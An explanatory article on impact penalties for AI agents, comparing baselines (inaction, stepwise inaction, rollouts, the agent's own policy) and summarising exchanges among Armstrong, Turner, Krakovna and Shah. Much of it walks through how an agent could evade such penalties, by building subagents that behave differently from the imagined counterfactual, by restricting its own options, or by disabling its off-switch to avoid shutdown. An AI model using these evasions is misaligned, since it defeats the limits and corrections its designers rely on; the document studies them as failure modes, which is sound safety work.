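# The agent's own counterfactual behaviour as the baseline of an impact penalty

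## Impact penalties and their baselines

An impact penalty lowers an AI agent's reward when the agent's action changes the world too much compared with a baseline, which is a reference state or course of events. Researchers proposed such penalties because designers can rarely write down everything they care about. For example, a robot rewarded for crossing a room quickly will break a vase that stands on the shortest path, because it gains nothing by keeping the vase whole. The designer could keep adding rules for vases, lamps and other objects without ever finishing the list. A penalty on change itself would also cover whatever the designer forgot.

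The best-known impact penalties count an action as large if it changes what an agent could achieve afterwards. The designer of such a penalty has to choose whether to measure this by what an ideal optimiser could do next or by what the agent itself would do next. Suppose a cleaning robot picks up the key to a storeroom to fetch a mop. An ideal optimiser holding that key could empty the storeroom, so by the first measure the robot has gained a good deal of power. The robot itself will take the mop and put the key back, so by the second measure hardly anything has changed.

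Most papers use an ideal optimiser as the baseline. A baseline of the agent's own behaviour is arguably closer to what people mean by impact, but it is circular, because the penalty depends on what the agent would do, which itself depends on the penalty.

### States, policies and values

Work on impact penalties models an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy, π, is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. One action is the noop, ∅, in which the agent does nothing for a step.

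A button that works only once can illustrate the rest of the notation. This invented example simplifies a gridworld (a small world of squares) from Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). In that gridworld, a robot gets its task reward the first time it steps on a blue button, and a second, auxiliary reward is attached to a red button. Here, the first press of a single button gives both a task reward (R0) of 1, which the agent is meant to earn, and an auxiliary reward (R) of 1, which is used only to measure change. Later presses give nothing. There are two states, unpressed and pressed, and two actions, press and ∅.

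Rewards that come later count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 now, 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two.

The value V^π(s) is the total discounted reward an agent expects from state s when it follows policy π. For the auxiliary reward, the unpressed state has value 1 if the policy presses at once, 0.9 if it waits one step and then presses, and 0 if it never presses. If the policy presses with probability 0.5 at each step, then V = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V, so V is about 0.91. The highest value any policy can reach is V*, which is 1 here. The hypothetical maximiser, an agent that takes over and pursues R alone, achieves this value.

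Q*(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and letting the maximiser continue. Pressing the button gives Q* = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, because the button gives no further reward once pressed. Waiting gives Q* = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because the maximiser presses at the next step. Q^π(s,a) instead assumes that the agent follows its actual policy π after taking a, so if π never presses the button, Q^π for waiting is 0.

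### The penalty and its parts

An agent with an impact penalty maximises the discounted sum of

R0 − ωD

where D is the measured impact of the action and ω is a positive weight. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split D into two design choices: a baseline state, and a measure of how far the actual state deviates from it. Designers can combine any baseline with any measure, and many of the known faults come from one choice or the other.

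The weight lets an agent do some irreversible things and avoid others. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the vase on the shortest path with an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Suppose the penalty ωD is 0.3 in both cases. The agent walks around the vase if going through it would save time worth only 0.1, but it breaks the eggs if the omelette is worth 1.

Turner's version of D is the one that most later discussion starts from. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call their method attainable utility preservation, or AUP. For a single auxiliary reward function the penalty is

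D(s,a) = |Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,∅)|

with both Q-values computed for R. In words: how much better or worse could a maximiser of R do if the agent acts now than if it does nothing for one step? For the button the answer is |1 − 0.9| = 0.1, because a maximiser that has waited can still press a moment later.

Some authors compare the values of states instead of Q-values. For the button this gives |V*(pressed) − V*(unpressed)| = |0 − 1| = 1, because state values exclude the reward already collected. The two conventions can give results that differ tenfold for the same press, so it helps to check which one an argument uses.

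With several auxiliary functions, Turner and colleagues add up the differences and divide by a scale, such as the sum of the Q*(s,∅), which makes the weight ω easier to interpret. In their test worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero. The summed difference then equals the scale, so the ratio is 1 and a goal worth 1 yields 1 − ω. If ω is above 1, the agent never goes to the goal. Naiff and Goel (2023), in their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, describe the natural way to tune ω, which is to start so high that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent completes the task. They point out that this is safe only if the agent passes smoothly from useless to harmful, with a usable range in between.

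The auxiliary functions need not relate to what the designers want, and Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random. The approach relies on a correlation between an agent's abilities to achieve different goals. Turner explained on the podcast AXRP that an agent that dies can achieve neither of two goals, and an agent that becomes faster probably gets better at both. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of arbitrary goals may therefore preserve its ability to pursue the right one, once somebody has worked out what that is.

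D counts increases in ability as well as decreases because Turner and colleagues want it to penalise avoiding shutdown. Suppose the designers are about to switch the agent off, and the agent can avoid this by hiding in the factory. Hiding raises every auxiliary value compared with being off. If D counted only decreases, the agent could hide without penalty, and the designers could no longer correct it.

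Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability measure replaces the arbitrary reward functions with one function for each state, which rewards reaching that state. It then averages only the losses in reachability compared with the baseline.

### One vase, three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues use a toy world in which a vase travels along a conveyor belt and breaks at the end. The figures here are made up to fit it. An episode lasts 20 steps, and if nobody touches the vase, it is broken from step 3 onwards. D is 1 when the vase is broken in only one of the actual state and the baseline, and 0 otherwise. The weight is 0.1, and there is no discounting, to keep the sums simple.

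The starting-state baseline compares every later state with the state in which the agent began. The vase was intact at the start, so an agent that stands still from step 3 to step 20 receives a penalty of 18 × 0.1 = 1.8 for a breakage it did not cause. It can avoid the penalty by lifting the vase off the belt, whether or not anyone wants that. Saving a vase may seem desirable, but Krakovna and colleagues' other example has a dish of sushi on the belt and a hungry person at the end, and there the same incentive makes the agent keep the sushi from that person. They call this behaviour interference.

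The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. An agent that stands still incurs no penalty, and the sushi arrives. Suppose instead that the task is to rescue the vase, for a reward of 1. In the baseline the vase is broken from step 3, so an agent that lifts it off and leaves it safe incurs a total penalty of 1.8 over the episode and ends with −0.8. Doing nothing earns 0. If the agent lifts the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back so that it breaks at step 6, the penalty is only 0.3 and the agent ends with 0.7. The best plan is therefore to rescue the vase and then destroy it. This behaviour is called offsetting, and it is not always a fault. Naiff and Goel mention a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries and ought to close it again.

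The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive by resetting at every step. It is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action and everything before that action had stayed the same. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so it adds no further penalty and the agent has no reason to put it back.

This baseline fails to penalise delayed effects. Suppose the agent places a whole vase on the belt. One step later the vase is whole in both the actual state and the baseline, so D is 0. When the vase finally breaks, it breaks in the baseline too, because by then the baseline includes the agent's earlier decision to put it there, so the agent is never penalised for destroying it.

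### Inaction rollouts

The remedy is to look further ahead before comparing. A rollout is the continuation of events for several steps under a stated policy, and in an inaction rollout that policy is to do nothing. The penalty then compares the action followed by k noops with k + 1 noops. Turner and colleagues make the comparison at a single later time. Krakovna and colleagues combine all later times in a rollout value,

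RV(s) = (1 − γ) × [V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …]

where s₀ is s itself and each later state follows from the one before it by a noop. Say that a whole vase within reach is worth 1 and a broken one 0, that γ is 0.9, and that a vase on the belt breaks after two steps. Then the state with the vase on the belt has a rollout value of 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. With the vase safely on the floor the value is 1. The comparison that gave 0 now gives 0.81.

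Turner and colleagues give a more worrying example, in which an agent will be switched off unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step in which the agent is on. With γ at 0.9, disabling the switch at once gives Q* = 10, and waiting a step gives Q* = 9. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the act determines whether the agent runs for ever or is switched off. The penalty is small because Q* assumes that the agent maximises the auxiliary reward after the noop. It would then disable the switch on the next step, so waiting loses very little reward. An inaction rollout reveals the difference because it keeps the agent idle until the shutdown has happened.

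Rollouts can penalise an agent for repairing its own mistake. Suppose the agent with the vase on the belt changes its mind and reaches out to take the vase off. If it acts, the rollout value is 1. If it does nothing, the vase is one step from breaking and the value is 0.1. D is therefore 0.9, so the agent is penalised for saving the vase, but it would receive no penalty for letting it fall. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, described a similar case to Turner: an agent opens a door, the wind threatens to wreck the house, and the penalty discourages the agent from closing the door again. Turner agreed that the baseline does not distinguish between the wind and people who respond to what the agent did, and said that he did not yet know a clean way to separate them.

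Doing nothing can also be a poor standard in itself. Naiff and Goel give the example of a self-driving car about to enter a curve, where a noop means a crash. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) observes more generally that neither the inaction baseline nor the stepwise one always represents a safe policy. In a comment on Armstrong's post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, one reader adds that on a winding road the stepwise baseline with rollouts can penalise the driver again at every turn of the wheel, because each turn averts a crash that occurs in the rollout.

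Some environments have no noop. Turner's example in the interview is an agent that moves down a branching tree and has to close off some options whatever it does. He suggested that a good default keeps important options open, but added that this was probably not the full story. Armstrong's *(In)action rollouts* defines rollouts for an arbitrary policy, not only the noop policy, so a designer could use the agent's own policy instead.

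### Whose abilities count

AUP and relative reachability are both what Armstrong calls indexical. Philosophers use the word for expressions such as "I" and "here", whose reference depends on who says them and where. An indexical penalty is defined in terms of the agent's own abilities, so V* is the value that this agent could obtain if it switched to maximising R, starting from its current state and with its current body.

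A non-indexical penalty refers to the state of the world, regardless of who caused it. The standard example is "twenty billion questions", which Naiff and Goel trace to a 2017 paper by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. The designers list an enormous number of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the brightness of the poles, and the agent has to keep them all near their baseline values.

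The two kinds of measure can easily give different results. If a robot is locked in a cupboard while the vase stands untouched on its table, the variables describing the vase do not change, but an indexical measure may record a large change because the robot can no longer reach the vase. If another machine carries the vase away but the robot could still fetch it back just as fast, the variables change and the robot's abilities do not. The second case matters because the agent might build the other machine itself, as a subagent.

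Filan asked why the penalty should concern the robot's abilities when a broken vase is a loss to its owner. Turner replied that convenience is a big part of the reason, because the designers know what actions a robot can take, while nobody has a good way to write down a human's. He also expects some connection between the robot's abilities and people's. If people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how much people have lost.

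Replacing V* with V^π leaves the penalty indexical, because it still refers to this agent, though now to what the agent will do with its abilities.

### Where the own-behaviour idea comes from

The idea comes mainly from a short 2020 exchange on the forum LessWrong between Armstrong and a commenter who writes as Gurkenglas. Armstrong was asking whether subagents let an agent escape its impact penalty. He considered rollouts under the agent's actual policy, but set them aside because they in effect become an inaction baseline once the subagent exists. Gurkenglas proposed that the imagined agent, which until then had only maximised the auxiliary reward, should bear an impact penalty as well. Asked to explain, Gurkenglas wrote, "Why not subtract ωD from every R (in a fixpointy way)?" The word "fixpointy" suggests a fixed point, a policy that is optimal under the penalty computed from that same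 policy. Armstrong replied that he did not understand the suggestion at all.

Published work has kept to inaction as the baseline. Naiff and Goel's review lists three baselines: the initial state, inaction from the start and inaction from now on. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares the starting-state, inaction and stepwise inaction baselines and chooses the last. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines AUP against a fixed baseline action. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the typical baseline in the side-effects literature as an agent that takes no action. No formal paper seems to have examined the agent's own counterfactual behaviour as a baseline, so the only sources are a few forum comments and what can be derived from the definitions.

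## How a penalty based on a hypothetical maximiser fails

V* is calculated as if the agent dropped its task and pursued the auxiliary reward R, but the agent really pursues R0 minus a penalty throughout. V* can therefore stay the same while the agent's behaviour changes a great deal, and an agent that understands how the designers calculate its penalty can look for plans with this property.

### Two buttons and a subagent

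In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong describes a gridworld that allows such a plan. The agent is a robot that moves one square per turn and can handle objects in the eight squares around it. It can assemble three parts to its west into a second robot, the subagent, which can do everything the agent can. The blue button, in the east, gives the task reward, and the red button gives the auxiliary reward. Each button gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on it. The red button is harmless here, but it represents something the designers want to keep out of the agent's reach.

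As long as the agent is alone, the best way to collect R is to walk straight to the red button. If the walk takes d turns, V* = γ^d. The agent starts eight turns away, so with γ at 0.9 (Armstrong leaves it open) V* begins at γ^8, or 0.43. Under the inaction baseline the comparison value stays at 0.43 throughout, because nothing moves in this world unless the agent does. Armstrong first penalises only increases in ability:

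D = max(0, γ^d − γ^8)

The agent incurs a penalty whenever it is fewer than eight turns from the red button. When the agent is one square away, D is 0.9 − 0.43 = 0.47.

A short corridor leads to the blue button in 9 turns but passes right beside the red one. A winding corridor takes 28 turns and keeps the agent at a safe distance. If ω is large, an agent on its own takes the winding corridor and earns γ^28, about 0.05. A subagent sent down the short corridor would earn γ^9, about 0.39, before discounting for the turns spent building it. Building the subagent gives a higher reward if it takes fewer than 19 turns. If it takes five, the subagent presses the blue button after 14 turns and the reward is worth 0.23, more than four times what the agent would earn by taking the winding corridor itself.

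The subagent can use the short corridor because D contains only the agent's own ability to obtain R. Once next to the red button, the subagent could press it in one move, but the agent is still at its starting point, eight turns away.

This works only if the agent cannot use the subagent to get R sooner. The agent therefore programs the subagent to do nothing until it sees that the agent is not pursuing R, and to get on with the task after that. To calculate V*, imagine that the agent now drops its task and walks to the red button. The subagent sees this and stays where it is, the walk takes eight turns, and V* is γ^8, exactly as in the baseline. D is 0. In reality the agent stands still, so the subagent sees that it is not pursuing R and sets off for the blue button. The imagined course of events and the real one separate at the agent's first move, and only the imagined one enters the penalty.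 (Gurkenglas objected that the instruction is circular, since what counts as pursuing R depends on what the subagent will do.)

To avoid the penalty, the agent has to give up control of the subagent. If the agent could shout "go south!" when the subagent was beside the red button, and the subagent would obey, the best policy for R would be to shout. V* would jump to 0.9, and the agent would incur the penalty. For the same reason, the agent writes the program early, makes it hard to change, and attaches the subagent's legs last. If it could still reprogram a nearly finished subagent, it could easily obtain R, which would raise V*.

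The obvious repair is to add the subagent's ability to the penalty. The designers would then have to define a subagent, and Armstrong doubts that they can. He gives the example of a boulder rolling past the red button. Nobody would ask what the boulder could achieve if it decided to turn south, because its momentum determines where it goes. But the laws of physics also prevent a subagent with a fixed program from turning south. A commenter on the post compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase, and expected that a robust measure would have to encode a good deal about its environment. Turner disagreed, calling responsibility a red herring in impact measurement.

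### What limits remain

The inaction baseline still places some limits on the subagent. If the subagent headed for the red button, the agent's best policy for R would be to wait for it to arrive, and V* would rise towards 1 as the subagent got closer. The agent therefore has to build a subagent that leaves the red button alone. This limit is much weaker than the one on the agent, which must not even go near the button.

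To show the difference, Armstrong changes the auxiliary reward so that it is given only if a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns, and places the button in the middle of the short corridor. A subagent can walk onto the button, pause for one extra turn and walk on without producing any auxiliary reward. The agent cannot do the same without penalty, because V* is calculated as if it would stay for an odd number of turns, whatever it intends. For the two robots, a limit on the agent's abilities has become a limit on outcomes, much as in twenty billion questions.

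Even this limit disappears under the stepwise inaction baseline. D is zero whenever the agent does ∅, because the actual state and the baseline state are the same. The agent can do ∅ forever once the subagent is running, so only building it could incur a penalty. Armstrong's agent programs the subagent to stay idle for two turns and then do whatever the agent likes. In his layout, the agent can reach the red button at least as soon as the subagent could, wherever the button is, so neither programming nor activating the subagent changes V*. After those two turns, the subagent can do anything, including press the red button.

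Longer rollouts help only if they use the policy that the agent actually follows. Suppose the designers use a different policy, π0. The agent can then program the subagent to preserve the agent's ability to obtain R while the agent follows π0, and to act without this restriction once the agent departs from π0. The subagent appears harmless in the rollout, but in reality the agent does ∅, so the subagent is unrestricted from the first turn on which π0 prescribes anything else. If the rollout also consists of noops, the subagent cannot distinguish it from reality, and the penalty includes the subagent's later effects on R.

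### Restricting one's own future actions

Armstrong's general conclusion is that an agent can evade a penalty defined by what it could do later by restricting its own later options, with or without a subagent. In the gridworld, an agent that can stop itself from turning while it walks can go straight down the short corridor, past the red button. It is never able to step onto the button, so V* never rises. A program that locks the agent out of certain choices would work equally well, as would an irreversible move that rules them out.

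The extreme case is an agent that sits in a box inside its own subagent. The subagent will obey the agent's orders in certain circumstances, but the agent ensures that those circumstances never arise. The penalty applies to the agent in the box, which hardly changes, while the subagent around it has nearly the same goal and far fewer restrictions.

One reader suggested to Turner that the trouble might come from modelling the agent as outside its environment. A decision to restrict oneself is a change inside the agent, so a penalty that measures only changes in the outside world does not include it. Turner found this plausible, and took it as a reason to think it somewhat more likely than not that no clean solution exists. Researchers still build on his measure, AUP. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses an extension of it, based on the agent's beliefs, as one of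 five components of an agent that is meant to accept correction.

### Gaining power and losing it

The results so far concern penalties on gaining ability. Penalties on losing ability remain much more effective once the agent builds a subagent, at least under the inaction baseline. Armstrong shows this in a second gridworld, where the agent starts 15 turns from the red button and can build a mobile subagent only by giving up its own legs. Here D is max(0, γ^15 − V*), which penalises the agent for becoming less able to obtain R.

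Suppose the agent builds an independent subagent anyway. If the subagent does not reach the red button within 15 turns, then the agent, which can no longer walk, could not have obtained R in that time, and V* has fallen below γ^15. If the subagent presses the button in time, the button is used up, V* falls to 0, and the agent incurs a penalty on every later turn. The agent can avoid the penalty only by building a subagent that still takes orders. It can then send the subagent past the red button to the blue one without penalty, because it could always have told the subagent to stop at the red one.

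The general proof compares the agent's ability with that of the agent and subagent together. Write v(s; π, ρ) for the auxiliary return from state s when the agent follows policy π and the subagent follows ρ. The subagent reacts to the agent, so its program is a function σ that gives a policy σ(π) for every policy π of the agent. If B is the value of the baseline state, the two excess abilities are

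P(agent) = max over π of v(s; π, σ(π)) − B

P(pair) = max over π and ρ of v(s; π, ρ) − B

The second maximum covers every combination in the first and many more, so P(pair) is at least as large as P(agent). A penalty on lost ability, max(0, −P), falls as P rises, so the pair's loss cannot exceed the loss that the penalty measures. If the agent keeps its penalty at zero, the pair has lost nothing either. A penalty on gained ability, max(0, P), rises with P, so the pair's gain can exceed the gain that the penalty measures.

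In an invented example, B is 0.43. If the agent can obtain 0.43 and the pair could obtain 0.90, the measured gain is 0, but the pair's gain is 0.47. If the agent can obtain only 0.20 and the pair could still obtain 0.90, the measured loss is 0.23, although the pair has lost nothing.

A penalty on gained ability still limits what the two machines really do. Whatever policy π the agent follows, the pair's actual behaviour is one of the candidates in the first maximum, so its auxiliary return cannot exceed B by more than P(agent). In the gridworld, this limit is the rule that the subagent must not press the red button.

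AUP penalises both increases and decreases in V*, so the agent must keep V* exactly at its baseline value. In Armstrong's recipe, the subagent cripples the agent until it can only do nothing or ask for more R. If the agent asks, the subagent supplies exactly as much R as the baseline would have allowed. The agent never does ask, and the subagent then supplies no more than that amount. In the gridworld, this subagent stays within eight squares of the red button and would go there if asked, but always take eight turns to do so. Armstrong compares this to carrying little cash but having a bank card.

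An agent might not be able to do this outside a toy world. With many auxiliary functions, the subagent has to satisfy many constraints at once, and Armstrong has not proved that it always can. He argues that a human found ways round the penalty in small cases, and that a capable subagent would have far more actions to choose from. Since almost anything useful triggers some penalty, a subagent is worth building even if it only reduces the penalty. He judged that under the inaction baseline a subagent would probably neutralise most of AUP's penalty but not that of relative reachability, which counts only losses. He added that the reverse would have been better for low impact, because designers have more reason to worry about an agent gaining power than losing it.

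### Turner's reply

Turner replied three days after Armstrong's post. He began with the auxiliary reward for staying switched on, which he thought a good proxy for power because an agent with more resources can usually keep itself running longer. But he conceded that a clever agent could gain power without changing its ability to earn this reward. It could build a machine that detects when the agent is trying to survive and then holds it to its original chance of survival. The agent could then gain any amount of power for its actual task while the penalty stayed at zero.

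His remedy was to drop the separate auxiliary reward and use the task reward in its place. He relied on what he calls the catastrophic convergence conjecture, according to which agents with badly chosen goals tend to cause catastrophes because power helps them reach those goals. If that is right, an agent that has no reason to gain power has no reason to cause a catastrophe. And since an agent wants power in order to earn more R0, the designers can penalise it for becoming better able to earn R0. Turner's equation 1 was AUP with the scale Q*(s,∅) and a separate R. Equation 2 gives the agent

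R0(s,a) − ω × |Q*_R0(s,a) − Q*_R0(s,∅)| / Q*_R0(s,∅)

The defence against tricks is an inequality. The penalised reward is R0 minus an amount that is never negative, so no policy can earn more of it than the best policy for R0 earns of R0. In every state, therefore,

V*_R0(s) ≥ V*_AUP(s)

where V*_AUP is the most the agent can earn after the penalty. An agent cannot keep V*_R0 low and at the same time give itself excellent prospects under its full objective. Turner concluded that a subagent that held V*_R0 down would damage the very thing the agent wants, and asked why the agent would build it.

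Armstrong answered that the subagent can cripple the agent so that all the agent's actions are equivalent, and then maximise R0 itself, without holding V*_R0 down. Suppose the subagent will earn a task reward worth 0.8 whatever the agent does. Then Q*_R0 is 0.8 for every action including ∅, the difference is 0, and the agent receives the full 0.8. The inequality still holds, with 0.8 on both sides, but it doesn't prevent this, because it limits V*_AUP and not the differences between actions that determine the penalty.

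### Equations 3 to 5

Turner made three further corrections. Let Δ be the expected V*_R0 of the next state if the agent takes action a, minus the same expectation if it takes ∅.

Q* includes the agent's immediate reward, so equation 2 penalises the agent for earning reward as well as for gaining power. Equation 3 replaces the difference in Q-values with |Δ|. Evan Hubinger pointed out that this change is safe only if it is safe for an agent to grab as much immediate reward as it can.

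Equation 4 rescales |Δ| by dividing it by V*_R0(s) − Q*_R0(s,∅), the amount the agent loses by idling for one step. Turner argued that an agent near its maximum needs to acquire ever more resources for each further gain. Moving from 0.9 to 0.99 of the maximum is a small difference, but it may involve taking power away from people. A penalty on the absolute difference would barely detect either this or an agent avoiding a shutdown five minutes away. If the new divisor is zero, doing nothing is already optimal, and the agent does nothing.

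Equation 5 counts only increases:

R0(s,a) − ω × max(Δ, 0) / [V*_R0(s) − Q*_R0(s,∅)]

The one-use button shows what the corrections do. The figures below were calculated for this example, with γ = 0.9. In the last column, the agent starts three steps from the button and takes one step towards it.

| Equation | Penalty for pressing | Penalty for one step closer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11ω | 0.11ω |
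| 3 | 1.11ω | 0.12ω |
| 4 | 10ω | 1.11ω |
| 5 | 0 | 1.11ω |

Equations 3 and 4 penalise the press heavily because it uses up the button, which reduces V*_R0 from 1 to 0. Equation 5 removes this fault, and Turner notes that the agent no longer incurs a penalty for taking a reward it can take only once. Equation 5 still penalises the agent for approaching the reward.

Turner tried equation 5 in the gridworld where an agent can disable its off-switch before going to the goal. Under equation 1, the agent disables the switch if the weight ω is 1 or less. Under equation 5, it does so only if ω is 0.125 or less, so it accepts correction over a much wider range of weights. The penalty in equation 5 comes from the steps the agent takes along the best route, whereas in equation 1 it came from reaching the goal. This is one small world, and Turner left open whether equation 5 produces mild behaviour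 in richer ones.

A reader found a weakness in the new divisor. If idling now would forfeit a very large reward, the divisor is large and the penalty for other gains in power shrinks. An agent could therefore make a large reward depend on what it does at a single moment, then gain power at that moment with little penalty. The reader imagined an agent that gives up its chance of colonising distant galaxies in return for total control of the Milky Way. Turner replied that bounded rewards might prevent this and that experiments could test for it to a limited extent.

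### A subagent that loses one turn

Equation 5 also fails against a subagent because of a loophole that a commenter called Ofer first pointed out. Armstrong described the loophole in private correspondence, which Turner printed below his own proposal.

Suppose the agent needs N turns to build a subagent, and building it is close to the best way of earning R0. The agent programs the subagent to check how long construction took. If it took N turns, the subagent restrains the agent for one turn and then starts maximising R0. If it took N + 1 turns, the subagent starts maximising R0 at once.

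At every turn of the construction, the agent can either continue or pause for one step (∅). Continuing gets the subagent ready on time but makes it lose a turn, while pausing gets it ready a turn late with no other loss. Suppose N is 5 and the subagent's work is worth 1 at the moment it starts, with a discount factor of 0.9 per turn. The work starts after six turns either way, so it is worth 0.9^6, or 0.53. Continuing gives the agent no advantage over ∅, so Δ is 0 and there is no penalty. After that the agent does ∅ for ever, which also incurs no penalty. The manoeuvre delays the subagent's work by only one turn, which reduces its value from 0.59 to 0.53.

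Armstrong added that AUP fails if an agent can place arbitrary restrictions on its own future actions, because the agent can then redefine V*. Turner basically agreed, and wondered whether some design would remove the agent's incentive to do this. He granted that none of his other improvements had solved the problem, and took this as some but not strong evidence that it is harder than the others. Armstrong remained sceptical of impact measures in general, but said he had been surprised that half of AUP held up.

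### Krakovna's and Shah's objections

Two other AI safety researchers, Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah, objected to using the task reward at all, even for an agent that builds no subagents. Krakovna argued that this discards what had made AUP attractive, which was that a random auxiliary reward has some chance of covering things that people value and the designers forgot. The task reward covers only what the designers already specified, and if that were a good account of what people want, nobody would need an impact penalty. In her example, an AI system earns reward by designing viruses in a laboratory. If it accidentally lets a virus escape and causes a pandemic, it incurs no penalty, because the accident makes it no better at designing viruses. It does incur a penalty for reading a biology textbook, because that improves its ability to design them.

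She also expected the penalty to produce an agent that, depending on ω, either does nothing or simply maximises R0. The button example supports this expectation. An agent three steps away that walks to the button and presses it earns a discounted reward of 0.729, and under equation 5 each step incurs a penalty of 1.11ω. With discounting, its total is about 0.73 − 3.01ω. The best policy is therefore to go straight to the button, exactly as without a penalty, if ω is below 0.24, and to stay put if ω is above 0.24. The agent has no more cautious way to reach the button, because pausing between steps only delays the reward.

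Turner accepted that the variant would do badly in ordinary tests of side effects. He had designed it for superintelligent agents. He thought such an agent would avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over it, so the first problem to solve was its pursuit of power. Krakovna was not convinced that catastrophes depend on power-seeking. She also noted that the favourable results from SafeLife, a larger test world, came from AUP with a separate auxiliary reward, so they do not support the new variant.

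Shah doubted that the idea behind the new penalty makes sense. Optimising for something over time means acting now so as to achieve more of it later, and he could not see how an agent could do that without becoming more able to achieve it. The one exception he saw was an agent that takes only immediate rewards, which would be useless. Turner compared the idea to telling a factory manager to make many paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make the workers stay longer or buy steel with fewer defects. He said he did not know which of these would count as increasing capacity.

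He supported the doubt with a derivation. Take a deterministic world in which ∅ changes nothing and R0 depends only on the state, and let the scale be constant. Then the penalty for moving from state s₀ to s₁ is ωγ[V*(s₁) − V*(s₀)], provided V* does not fall. Over a whole path each V* appears twice, once as the state the agent enters and once as the state it leaves, and most of it cancels. Apart from terms that depend only on the starting state, the agent maximises the discounted sum of

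R0(s) − ω(1 − γ)V*(s)

The agent therefore incurs a penalty for being in good states, in proportion to how good they are. Shah thought this closer to satisficing, where an agent settles for a good enough result, or to quantilisation, where it picks at random from the better options, and he would rather use one of those simpler methods. He preferred AUP with separate auxiliary rewards. He considered it a good proxy for power except in very odd circumstances or when a strong optimiser works against it, and Armstrong's subagent is such a case.

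### From ability to behaviour

Turner's corrections changed the reward, scale and sign of the penalty but kept V*. V* describes the auxiliary return the agent could achieve, so an agent that can change its own options can change V* without changing its plans. A designer could instead use V^π, the auxiliary return under the agent's actual policy. The designer then doesn't have to imagine replacing the agent's reward function, a change that a subagent might detect.

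This gives up some protection. In his discussion with Shah, Turner described an agent that makes ten paperclips a day but has also taken over the planet and controls a conglomerate that could make millions. If the agent never uses the conglomerate, a V^π that counts paperclips has the same value as it would for an agent that only makes ten a day. Likewise, V^π is zero in Armstrong's first gridworld with or without the subagent, because neither robot ever presses the red button.

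When a subagent does affect R, however, V^π can change even when V* does not. Suppose the agent is two turns from the red button and switches on a subagent that stands idle for two turns and presses the button on the third. V* is 0.81 before and after, because the agent could still reach the button first. The agent does not intend to go there, though, so V^π is 0 without the subagent and 0.73 once it is running.

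## Three ways to use the agent's own behaviour

Replacing V* with V^π is only one way to bring the agent's own policy into an impact penalty. Turner's penalty

D(s,a) = |Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,∅)|

contains a comparison action, ∅, and a value, Q*, which assumes that a hypothetical maximiser takes over after one step. If the designer adds a rollout, the penalty also contains a policy that runs for several steps before the maximiser takes over. The agent's policy π can go into any of these three places while the others stay as they were, and the resulting penalties behave quite differently. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, average D over a whole set of auxiliary reward functions, but one function R is enough to show the differences.

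Armstrong calls the rollout version the "actual policy rollout". The other two versions have no name in the sources, and their formulas come from substituting π into Turner's definition. The worked figures are invented.

### The comparison action

A penalty that compares every action with ∅ treats idleness as normal. For Naiff and Goel's self-driving car, idleness on a curve means a crash, so almost any turn of the wheel counts as a large impact. The designer could instead compare the action with b, the action the agent would otherwise have taken:

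D_action(s,a) = |Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b)|

If b is the turn the car would normally make, ordinary driving incurs no penalty. (If π chooses at random, Q*(s,b) becomes an average over the possible actions.)

It is hard to define what the agent would "otherwise" do. The simplest choice for b is π(s), the action that the policy prescribes, but then an agent that follows its policy always has a = b, so D_action is 0 at every step. If the policy is to walk through the vase, the agent incurs no penalty for breaking it, though it would incur one for walking round. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) explains that a baseline is meant to filter out outcomes that the agent did not cause. A baseline that is the agent's own plan also filters out the outcomes that the agent did cause. To get a useful penalty, the designer has to specify what the agent would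 do if something were different, for example if action a were unavailable, and that requires a theory of counterfactuals.

In the comments on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Gurkenglas suggested using the action that maximises R as b instead. Each auxiliary function then has its own comparison action. Since the best action in state s is worth V*(s), the penalty becomes V*(s) − Q*(s,a), the attainable R that the agent gives up. Gurkenglas considered this equivalent to keeping ∅ and assuming that no time passes while the agent does nothing, so that the penalty compares against the state the agent was just in. Armstrong objected that this distorts the comparison when rewards fluctuate over time, and that it does not stop the agent from building a subagent.

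Turner has a further objection to using the current state as the baseline, although he likes the idea and often returns to it. He raised it in the comments on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020) by Victoria Krakovna, who posts as Vika. An agent that is running and could prevent its own shutdown has a high V*. If it lets people switch it off, V* drops sharply, so the penalty for accepting shutdown is large.

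### The rollout

With a rollout, the agent's policy enters after the two courses of events have separated. Write s_a and s_∅ for the states that follow a and ∅. The penalty is

D_rollout(s,a) = |RV^π(s_a) − RV^π(s_∅)|

RV^π(x) = (1 − γ) × [V*(x₀) + γV*(x₁) + γ²V*(x₂) + …]

where x₀ is x and the agent reaches each later state by following π. The hypothetical maximiser is still there, because each V* measures how well it could do if it took over at that point.

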